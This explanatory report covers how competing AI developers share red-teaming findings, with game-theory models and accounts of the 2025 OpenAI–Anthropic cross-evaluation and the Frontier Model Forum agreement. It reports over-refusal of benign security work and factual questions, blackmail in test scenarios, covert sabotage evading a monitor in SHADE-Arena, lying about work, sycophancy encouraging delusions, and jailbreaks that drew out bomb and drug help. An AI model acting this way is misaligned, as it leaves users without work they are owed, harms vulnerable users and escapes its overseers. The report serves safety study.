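# How rival AI developers share security test results and admit weaknesses, and how governments broker it

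## What rival AI developers could tell each other, and what each stands to gain or lose

A few AI developers, or labs, build the most capable models and compete for the same customers. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Each also attacks its own models to find weaknesses, which is called security testing or red-teaming. Some of these findings would be useful to other developers, because one trick can work on several companies' models. But sharing a finding reveals that the developer's own product had a flaw, which a competitor or regulator might use against it.

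Suppose testers at one developer find that typing an odd string of characters after a question about making a poison gets their model to answer when it would normally refuse. They have not tried this on a competitor's model, but it probably works there too. The developer can fix its own model and say nothing, tell the competitor's security team, or tell an industry body or government office and leave the rest to them. It can also publish the finding, which would alert the competitor but reveal the method to people who want to make poison at the same time.

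*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes "universal flaws" that can affect many AI systems at once. Outside researchers asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues several times where to report a flaw that concerned more than one developer. Often the researchers had to report it to several places, each with its own form and rules, because an organisation that receives such a report does not pass it on by default.

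### Coordinated disclosure

Software engineers handle much the same problem through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the two agree on a date. The finder publishes the flaw on that date, or earlier if the maker has a repair ready. Secrecy until then protects users, because attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they read about it. The deadline matters because a maker might never repair a flaw it knew would stay secret. When several makers' products share a flaw, someone has to tell all of them at about the same time, because attackers can learn from one maker's published repair where to look in the other products. The CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, does this work for ordinary software.

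The routine is less consistent for AI models. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight coordinate to some extent with other organisations, nine allow public disclosure, and only three accept anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form for ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Developers told the researchers that to repair a flaw they need the model's name and version, how the user accessed it, and the user's location. Most forms have a field for the name but collect the other details only as free text or not at all.

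Longpre and colleagues built a system that lets a reporter send one form to several developers, coordinators and registries. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that sort reports by tags. Meta would subscribe to reports tagged with its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency might subscribe to everything about cybersecurity.

These proposals would save outside researchers a lot of trouble. A developer with a finding about its own model already knows whom to contact, but it needs a reason to tell its competitors. Coordinated disclosure doesn't provide one, because it only settles who is told first and when.

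### Five kinds of information

A developer's reasons for silence are stronger or weaker depending on what it has to disclose. The trick with the odd characters exploits a model vulnerability, a weakness in a model or its safeguards that lets someone make the model do what its developer meant to prevent. A developer that reports one admits that its own safeguards failed. The admission does little harm if every other model has the same weakness and more if only its own does, but the developer can't be sure beforehand which is the case. The competitor gains most, since it can repair its model before an attacker tries the trick on it.

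Security test results contain more information: which tests a developer ran, how the model did on each, and what dangerous things it could do. Any embarrassment falls on the developer that made the model, so it matters a great deal whether a developer shares results about its own model or a competitor's. Results from a model that is not yet on sale also reveal to competitors what its developer is planning to release. The benefits of sharing are that competitors learn which tests are worth running, and a government that sees the results learns how capable the models have become.

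An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or went beyond its authority. Longpre and colleagues distinguish incidents, which have already happened in the real world, from flaws, which may not have hurt anybody yet. Incidents are the hardest thing for a developer to admit, because victims may sue and customers may leave. Disclosing an incident helps other developers with similar systems and the people whom the next one would hurt.

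The law may also require a developer to report an incident. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes such reports from information sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It describes sharing as continuous, usually voluntary, and running in all directions, while incident reporting follows a particular event and runs only from the company to an authority. The Forum recommends leaving near misses and other minor events to the voluntary channels. This is sensible, because a company that must formally report every oddity will probably look less hard for oddities, but the Forum's members also have an interest in limiting what they must report.

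Developers could also tell each other who is trying to misuse or steal their models, and with which accounts, tools and methods. This helps other developers because a group banned by one company can open an account with another. Sharing the information does little harm to a developer's reputation if the attack failed, but if it succeeded, the developer is also disclosing an incident. Customers may have reason to object, since the records of an attack can include data about people who had no part in it.

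The last kind of information is flaws that AI models find in ordinary software, such as a web browser. The model's developer may even want to advertise these flaws, since the embarrassment falls on the browser's maker. The maker and the browser's users are the ones who most need to know. Rival AI developers gain little from such a report except being spared the work of finding the same flaw. Coordinated disclosure suits this kind of information almost unchanged, though a long list of unrepaired flaws is itself worth stealing.

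### Three forms of channel

Direct contact between two firms is the quickest way to pass any of this on, and it lets their engineers ask each other questions. But the recipient then knows whose model failed. Six developers would also need fifteen separate agreements, one for each pair, on who may see the information and what they may do with it.

An industry body can replace the fifteen agreements with one. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed such an agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. An industry body can also act as a broker, receiving information from competitors and deciding what to pass on, to whom and in what form. For instance, it can leave out the name of the firm that supplied the information.

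A government can also be the broker. The American and British testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, each deal with several developers, and a developer may voluntarily brief an agency on its red-teaming results. A government office can combine what companies tell it with information from other sources. But another part of the same government may fine or sue those companies. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage, and that companies will share less if joining a scheme exposes them to reporting duties. A safe harbour, a legal promise not to use the information against the firm that shared it, addresses part of this fear. Competitors who talk to each other must also comply with antitrust law, whichever channel they choose.

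### A worked example

Suppose two developers have each found one vulnerability that probably affects the other. A firm that is told about a vulnerability gains 10 points, since it avoids an attack or saves months of testing. Telling the other firm loses it 3 points, for the engineers' time, the embarrassment and the help it gives to a competitor. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their proportions matter. Each cell below lists the first firm's result first.

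| | Second firm tells | Second firm keeps silent |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm tells** | 7 and 7 | −3 and 10 |
| **First firm keeps silent** | 10 and −3 | 0 and 0 |

If the second firm tells, the first firm gets 7 by telling and 10 by keeping silent. If the second firm keeps silent, the first gets −3 by telling and 0 by keeping silent. Silence is better by 3 in both cases. The second firm reasons the same way, so both keep silent and get 0, although each would have got 7 if both had told. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Good will between the firms doesn't change the result, because even a firm certain that the other will tell does better by keeping silent.

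Things change if the two firms expect to go on finding vulnerabilities. Let each firm tell as long as the other does, and let a single silence end all sharing for good. Call δ the worth of the next round as a fraction of the present one. It is low if managers are impatient, or if they doubt that there will be a next round at all. A firm that always tells gets 7 now, 7δ in the next round, 7δ² in the one after, and so on, which adds up to 7/(1 − δ). A firm that keeps silent gets 10 once and nothing afterwards. Telling therefore pays if

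7/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, that is, if δ ≥ 0.3.

In general the threshold is the cost of telling divided by the value of being told.

A broker can help by removing the names from reports. Suppose this spares firms much of the embarrassment and reduces what a firm loses by telling from 3 to 1. The threshold then falls to 0.1, so even firms that put little weight on the future, or have little confidence that the arrangement will last, would take part. In a single exchange, firms would still keep silent, because telling would bring a loss and nothing in return.

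Sometimes a firm benefits from warning a rival, because one developer's accident can hurt the whole industry. Customers may lose confidence in AI products generally, or a legislature may pass a hasty law. If the firm loses 3 by giving the warning but gains 4 from preventing the accident, it comes out ahead even if the exchange happens only once and the rival shares nothing in return. If it gains only 2, its net loss is 1, and the threshold for repeated exchange falls to 0.1, the same as with the broker.

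The example leaves out leaks. A report that reaches an attacker or a journalist does far more damage than one that stays with the recipient. If there is a one in ten chance of a leak that would make the teller lose 20, the expected loss from telling rises from 3 to 5 and the threshold rises to 0.5. Brokers leak too, or their members believe that they do. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT of passing its vulnerability reports to third parties and cut its ties with the centre (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005, *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*). In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

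Developers also differ in how much they know. If the smaller firm's reports are worth only 4 to the larger one, the larger firm's threshold is 3/4. If they are worth less than 3, the larger firm loses on every exchange and won't share, however patient it is. It would need a subsidy or a common interest of the kind described above.

The example takes for granted, too, that each firm can see whether the other has told everything. In practice a firm that keeps quiet can say that it found nothing. If a silence comes to light only with probability *q*, and sharing ends only when it does, the threshold becomes

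*c* / (*c* + (*b* − *c*)*q*),

where *b* is the value of being told and *c* the cost of telling. With the original 10 and 3, a firm whose silences come to light half the time needs a δ of about 0.46. This is a difficulty for the broker that removes names, because members who cannot see who told also cannot see who kept silent. At a cost of 1, the threshold is back at 0.3 once the members notice only about one silence in four. A broker can get round the problem by keeping its own private count of who has contributed.

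A firm may report something false, or something true but worthless. The recipient can check a reported vulnerability in minutes by trying it on its own model. But if a competitor says that a dangerous capability did not show up in testing, the recipient can check this only by running the test itself on the competitor's model.

### What formal studies predict

Economists worked on this problem for ordinary computer security some twenty years ago. The American government was then urging firms to join information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, through which the firms of one industry exchange warnings about security threats. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, asked what firms would do with such an arrangement. They imagine two firms, each with a body of data to protect. A firm spends *x* on security and loses a fixed sum *L* if an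 attacker gets in. Its partner spends *x*′ and shares a portion θ′ of what it learns, so that the firm also has the benefit of θ′*x*′. The firm chooses its own spending to make the sum of expected loss and expense as small as possible:

*P*(*x*, θ′*x*′) · *L* + *x*.

*P* is the probability of a breach. It falls as either kind of protection grows, by less and less each time.

If an authority sets and enforces how much each firm shares, each firm spends no more than it would alone, and usually less, because it can use its partner's knowledge. In one numerical example, the first firm would spend 10 on its own and the second 8. When the first shares a quarter of its knowledge and the second shares half, their spending drops to about 6.9 and 6.3, and both remain as secure as before. Their combined costs would be lowest if they spent 6.41 and 8.45. The second firm spends less than that because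 it doesn't count the benefit to its partner.

Whether security improves depends on how well the partner's knowledge substitutes for a firm's own spending. Gordon and colleagues give one formula for *P*, the chance of a breach, under which a firm that stands to lose 100 and receives knowledge worth 3 from its partner cuts its spending from 9 to 4. Its chance of a breach still halves, from 10 to 5 per cent. Under another formula, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than its expected losses increase. But a government that promotes sharing to reduce breaches might be disappointed.

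In Gordon and colleagues' model, when each firm decides how much to share, sharing falls to zero. The reason is less obvious than in the worked example, because here sharing costs nothing and a firm gains no advantage from a competitor's breach. But the more a firm tells its partner, the less the partner spends on security, and the less the partner then has to tell in return. So a firm does better by keeping quiet. Gordon and colleagues point to a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified an ISAC. The survey is consistent with the model's prediction, but it cannot show that free-riding was the reason.

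Their remedy is to charge each member for the other members' actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared and spent as they should. Each firm then bears the full cost of not sharing, and in the ideal case charges and subsidies cancel out. Whoever runs the scheme would need to know every member's losses and how each member's spending affects its risk. AI developers that need an incentive to share information are unlikely to hand over that much of it.

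Gal-Or and Ghose come to a much more hopeful conclusion. Their two firms sell competing products. Each decides how much to invest in security and how much to share, and afterwards they set their prices. Sharing has a cost of its own, since news of a breach may leak out and frighten customers away. It also does something that it cannot do in the earlier study: customers who know that a firm learns from its competitor have more confidence in the firm's product and buy more of it. The change in demand for firm *i*'s product, with *j* as its competitor, is

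*B*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ − *k* *t*ⱼ + *d* *t*ⱼ*s*ⱼ − *g*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ).

Here *t* is investment in security and *s* is the extent of sharing, from 0 to 1. The fraction *k* measures how many customers the competitor's investment draws away, *d* measures the added confidence from what the competitor shares, and *g* is the damage from leaks.

If *d* is positive and *k* not too large, a firm that shares or invests more induces its competitor to do more of both. Larger firms share more because they can spread the benefit over more sales. Firms also share more when their products are close substitutes. By sharing, a firm makes its competitor's product more attractive, so the competitor raises its price, which lets the firm raise its own. This easing of price competition is worth most where customers switch easily. Customers therefore pay for part of the firms' gain through higher prices, although Gal-Or and Ghose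 calculate that society as a whole is still better off with sharing. They add that the firms must not use their meetings to agree on prices.

Much of this follows from what Gal-Or and Ghose assume. In their model, the first bit of sharing gains a firm more through demand than it loses through leaks, and the last bit loses it more than it gains. It follows almost at once that firms will share something but not everything. The worked example differs because a firm loses 3 as soon as it tells anything. If *d* is negative, Gal-Or and Ghose find that nobody shares, as in the earlier study.

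The two results differ because the models treat customers differently. To isolate free-riding, Gordon and colleagues assumed that one firm's breach has no effect on the other firm's profits. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference to the extra demand that sharing creates. They also show that firms share less when shared knowledge lowers a competitor's cost per unit instead of its fixed costs, because the competitor can then cut its price. The result is then close to free-riding again. AI developers may well be in this position. A filter that screens every question costs money each time someone uses the model, so advice that makes the filter cheaper also lets the competitor charge less.

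The sign of *d* among AI developers probably varies with the kind of information. A vulnerability that affects every model threatens confidence in all of them, and customers have nowhere safer to go. But if one developer's system causes an incident that its rivals' systems would not have, customers can switch to a rival. Firms will therefore probably share universal flaws sooner than embarrassing incidents, even under the same agreement and with the same broker.

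Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote about AI developers directly, and all three worked at OpenAI at the time. They asked whether companies in a race to be first will spend too little on making their systems safe. To cooperate, in their sense, is to keep up an acceptable level of such spending while trusting that the others do the same. Sharing information is one means to this end. They use a table like the one above. Let *a* be a firm's result when both cooperate, *b* when it alone cooperates, *c* when it alone defects, and *d* when both defect (these letters have nothing to do with the earlier ones). If the firm thinks that the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

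*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In this analysis, five things make a firm more likely to cooperate. It may trust the other firm more, or expect to gain more if both cooperate. It may also have less to lose from cooperating alone, less to gain from exploiting the other's cooperation, or more to lose if neither cooperates.

With the numbers of the worked example, the left side of the condition is 10*p* − 3 and the right side is 10*p*. The condition therefore fails however much a firm trusts its rival, and telling becomes worthwhile only if the payoffs change. Suppose that two firms which both tell can also build a better repair together, worth another 5 to each. Then *a* is 12 and the condition becomes 15*p* − 3 > 10*p*. Trust now matters, because a firm will tell if it thinks the chance that the other will tell is above 60 per cent. This supports one of the strategies that Askell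 and colleagues recommend, joint research on safety and security. They concede that companies find it hard to separate research results from product plans, and that such work has to comply with antitrust law.

Askell and colleagues are less pessimistic than Gordon and colleagues about voluntary cooperation, mainly because they allow for repeated interaction. In the 2003 study, each firm chooses only once how much to share, so its partner cannot retaliate later by withholding information. Askell and colleagues expect real developers to deal with each other repeatedly, which gives each company a reason to cooperate early and earn the others' trust. They therefore suggest that companies open up to each other step by step, so that there is less to gain from cheating at any one step. They acknowledge that their table is crude. It assumes that companies either cooperate or defect, always deliberately,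 and that each can see exactly what the other has done. The last assumption is doubtful for developers who cannot inspect each other's tests.

Askell and colleagues disagree with Gal-Or and Ghose about close competitors. They think closely matched developers will find it harder to cooperate, while Gal-Or and Ghose's 2005 study finds that close competition leads to more sharing. The results differ because the firms compete for different things. In the 2005 study, firms sell established products and suffer from low prices, so a firm benefits when a competitor becomes stronger and charges more. Askell and colleagues assume a race in which coming first is worth much more than coming second, so anything that speeds up a competitor threatens the firm's place, especially if the competitor is close. They do not claim to know that AI development is such a race, and they point out that companies that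 enter a market later often do better than the first.

The same uncertainty affects how much repeated exchange encourages sharing. Askell and colleagues note that if AI progresses very fast, developers may be closer to a single exchange, since a company that gets far enough ahead no longer needs the others' goodwill. In the worked example, two firms that deal with each other directly would stop sharing if they valued the next round at less than 0.3 times the present one. With a broker that had cut the loss from sharing to 1, they would stop only if that value fell below 0.1.

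## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with no government or industry body as broker. The tests covered whether a model acts as its developer intends (alignment) and how easily users can misuse it. Both companies published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) contains Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own separately.

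Bowman and colleagues write that the companies agreed to the exercise in early summer, but don't say which one proposed it. They thank D. Sculley, Kai Xiao and Wojciech Zaremba at OpenAI for facilitating it, and also Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research. Apollo works with both companies, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, so Hobbhahn was well placed to bring them together. Bowman and colleagues don't specify what he did, however.

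### Access and terms

Each company tested the other's models through an API, the interface that lets customers connect their own software to a model. Any paying customer could have done much the same, but under the agreement each company also switched off some of the external filters that block dangerous requests, so that the testers could see how the model itself would respond. The companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings.

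Anthropic tested two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on sale. Each company compared the results with those of its own models.

The two companies had slightly unequal access to each other's models. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and published extracts from it, while Anthropic had to leave out any test that depended on seeing a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its testing tools didn't work well with the API that o3-pro required.

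This arrangement avoided part of the problem in the worked example above. Each company looked for flaws in the other's models, so neither had to admit a flaw that only it knew about. They also published on the same day, so neither was exposed alone. The pilot tested models already on sale, which was the kind of small first step that Askell and colleagues recommended.

### Harmful requests

The most embarrassing results for OpenAI concerned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Bowman and colleagues had a version of Claude Opus 4 play the user in long simulated conversations, starting from 250 prompts. They based the misuse scores on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude graded the answers, usually without being told which model had written them.

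The testers gave the two GPT models a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that encouraged them to cooperate. The models then gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and planning terrorist attacks, usually after a simple direct request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but took more persuading. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were about equally cautious. In a separate test, an automated investigator made 50 attempts on each model, choosing its own line of attack, and o3 did no better than the Claude models.

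OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to the models, each disguised in about 20 ways, known as jailbreaks. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. But after reading the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader, which had counted some answers as failures because the model steered the user towards something lawful instead of refusing outright.

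Models from both companies answered harmful requests disguised as questions about how people had done something in the past. Asked this way, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 listed effective tactics for promoting racism, with a note that the history was educational. OpenAI's o4-mini explained how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors. The disguise worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while o3 mostly resisted it. This was a universal flaw in Longpre and colleagues' sense, and the exercise gave both developers examples from their own models.

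### Refusals and flattery

Each company found that the other's models refused too often, though in different situations. Anthropic counted refusals of requests that only looked dangerous, such as routine security work. OpenAI's o3 refused inappropriately in about 4 per cent of these conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1 per cent.

OpenAI tested the models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. On questions about music, Sonnet 4 refused 81 per cent and got only a quarter of the rest right. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more facts. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had the best result on that test, ahead of the company's reasoning models. On a second set of questions, o3 got more right than the Claude models because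 it attempted more, while its ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as theirs.

Anthropic tested both companies' models for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed delusional. They usually suggested at first that the user seek help, but began encouraging the delusions after a few turns. In one conversation, a simulated user had stopped taking an antipsychotic drug and described a friend who could put out streetlights by walking under them, and GPT-4.1 praised the user's courage. Even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed that an oncologist was poisoning them.

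### Obedience and deception

The Claude models did best on tests of whether a model obeys its system prompt when a user tries to persuade it not to. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores for keeping a password secret. When users pressed a model over several turns to break its instructions, both Claude models beat o3. OpenAI expected this because its testers had written those conversations to defeat its own models.

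In another test, each model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. The most effective attack was to calmly claim to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson. This worked on all but one of the models.

Both companies also tested for deception and sabotage. In Anthropic's fictional office scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Bowman and colleagues had to change the set-up for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with those for the others. Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can carry out an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their testing software, which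 handicapped the OpenAI models. Claude Opus 4 was slightly more inclined than the other models to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

OpenAI and Apollo had designed 13 scenarios that tempt a model to break a promise, sabotage a task or lie about its work, and OpenAI ran each one 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average rates of such scheming, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on did badly. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models. OpenAI's researchers noticed that o3 usually planned its lies openly in its reasoning, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid words connected with lying even when it went on to deceive. Anthropic thus learned from a competitor something that would matter to any developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning.

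### How much the results show

Both companies chose their own tests, which biased the results in both directions. OpenAI developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude. Such tests can make a competitor's models look better than they are, because their weaknesses may lie elsewhere. But testers also know their own models better, which can put a competitor's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic made OpenAI's models use tools through a plain-text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. It is impossible to say which bias was larger. Both companies warned against exact comparisons, and Bowman and colleagues call their absolute scores meaningless because the choice of prompts was fairly arbitrary.

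Each company published results that put its competitor ahead. Bowman and colleagues rated o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as Anthropic's models or better, and OpenAI ranked Claude first at resisting users who contradict its instructions. These admissions make the reports more believable. However, each company saw the other's results before publication, and outsiders cannot tell whether this changed either report, or which tests the companies decided not to run.

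The choice of models made the exchange low-risk for both companies. No decision to release a model depended on the results, and by the time they came out, both companies had newer products. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared in early August, after the tests, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Deccan Chronicle. OpenAI could therefore report bad results for GPT-4o and claim that GPT-5 did better. The exercise shows that two close competitors will exchange results when the risk is low, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do the same with an unreleased model.

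It is also hard to show that the tests led to fixes. Bowman and colleagues report that Opus 4.1 was significantly better than Opus 4 on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy, and OpenAI reports similar gains for GPT-5. But both models came out about a month after testing ended, so much of the work on these improvements was probably already under way. OpenAI writes that Anthropic's findings "generally align with our own active research priorities".

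The clearer benefit was to the testing itself. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests for whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour because they covered situations outside its usual priorities. Bowman and colleagues found ways to improve their own tests by running them on unfamiliar models.

### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, between the tests and the publication of the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of using its programming tool, Claude Code, while they prepared GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. It called the decision disappointing and said Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. This account comes from Crouse (2025), *Claude API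 Controversy*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which both follow a report in Wired.

In June, the month the mutual tests began, Anthropic had already cut off most access to Claude for Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the firm. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

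Anthropic made an exception in August for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse said the exception covered OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would qualify. The companies still published their joint results four weeks later. However, they had finished the tests before Anthropic cut off access, so the publication does not show whether the arrangement could survive such a dispute.

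The exception for safety testing is also difficult to apply. OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, and on how they handled child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. The last three are ordinary subjects for a safety test, but OpenAI could also use the results to improve a competing product. Companies that agree to allow safety testing can therefore still disagree about what the tester may do with the results.

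### Former colleagues and joint papers

Some staff at the two companies already knew each other. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, as Deccan Chronicle notes, and Amanda Askell also moved to Anthropic after the 2019 study of cooperation. Former colleagues know whom to call and whether to believe the answer, and engineers at rival firms in other industries have traded know-how through such ties.

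Such trust could change the outcome in the version of the worked example where two firms can build a better repair together, but not in the original. Staff who change employers may also take commercial secrets with them, so the old employer has reason to be wary.

There is little direct evidence that old friendships made the 2025 tests possible. Both companies' experience with the same outside tester, Apollo, may have mattered as much. Apollo had tested models for both companies before release, and they had published its findings in the documents that accompanied o3 and Claude Opus 4.

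Researchers at competing developers also write papers together. In one that OpenAI cites, staff of several companies, including Anthropic, describe monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of scheming as effective but fragile. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a joint study published in October 2025, found that many published defences for language models fail once attackers adapt to them. Employers can approve such papers more easily than mutual tests, because researchers can study a general method or a published defence without revealing an unknown weakness in their own company's product. For the same reason, the papers give competitors less help in repairing a particular model.

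### Talks about a second round

Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. Working directly with another developer took a lot of organising, and testers often needed experience with models they didn't know well. Bowman's team thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers with less effort. Anthropic was already doing this with SHADE-Arena and its blackmail scenarios.

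The companies nevertheless discussed another round in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* appeared on 21 September. A Chinese summary of it, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, dates the discussions between the companies and their lawyers to earlier in the year. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

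Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, published on an investment site, that the companies had dropped the deal at the contract stage. He blamed "a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape". None of the three describes a signed agreement or new test results.

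The deal excluded models that were not yet on sale, so it would have kept the main limit of the 2025 exercise even if the companies had signed it. Both companies have since offered outsiders more access than they were prepared to offer each other. According to Mint, Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that build the models.

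## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement and the 2026 talks on a standards body

OpenAI and Anthropic needed lawyers and a new contract to plan a second round of mutual tests. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a standing agreement, so they can share information with each other without negotiating terms first. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, but xAI is not a member.

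To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can develop frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, or deploy them at scale. It also needs a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists these conditions and the board members, who come one from each member company and mostly hold policy jobs. The companies whose secrets the Forum handles therefore also run it. The Forum is small, with revenue of about $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

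### The agreement of March 2025

All the Frontier Model Forum's members signed the agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what members could share and what legal protection they needed. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), described it to a congressional subcommittee as a voluntary side agreement. Signatories may share information but do not have to.

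The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Capabilities of concern include those related to weapons and cyberattacks, as well as a model's ability to operate without human control.

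The members deliberately kept the scope narrow. They wanted to focus on serious risks to public safety, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will keep taking part only if what they receive is useful. The agreement has no separate category for incidents, although a company could share the vulnerability that an incident exposed. Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic found in their 2025 tests, such as models encouraging deluded users, would probably fall outside the agreement too, because the harm it can do, though real, is not the kind the members wanted to address.

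The Frontier Model Forum has not published its procedure for passing on information. The best indication comes from trials it ran before the announcement. Anthropic had published several jailbreak vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had published reports on people who misused its models. The Forum briefed members on the main lessons and helped notify researchers who did the same work at the other companies. These trials required little trust because the companies had already published the material.

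Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, which include improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. Another is looking for vulnerabilities, but only in the recipient's own systems. Suppose Microsoft receives a set of jailbreaks that worked on Claude. It may try them on its own models and generate similar examples to train those models to refuse, but it may not put them in a sales presentation about Claude's weaknesses.

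These limits make it less risky for a company to share information, provided that the other companies respect them. But a breach would be hard to detect, because the engineers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests may work alongside those who make it more capable, and nobody outside the company can see which of them used the information.

The Forum describes the exchange as secure and confidential, with legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It doesn't disclose whether it removes the name of the company that supplied an item. With only six members, removing the name might do little to hide the supplier, because a jailbreak written for one company's model often reveals which company that is.

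The narrow scope and the permitted uses also help with antitrust law, since none of the categories include prices or product plans. But in June 2026, fifteen months after the members signed, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what companies could share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could demand to see information that a company had volunteered to the government.

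### What the members have shared

On 16 February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a report on the first year of sharing. It claims that members successfully shared information in the categories covered, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A repository of jailbreaks is more useful than a single example because the recipient can automatically run the whole collection against its own model, see which attacks succeed, and run it again after each fix.

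The members also used the agreement to work on dual-use prompts, questions that could come from a scientist or security engineer with good reasons or from an attacker. They developed example sets for testing models and guidance on how models should answer such questions. Askell and colleagues recommended this kind of joint work.

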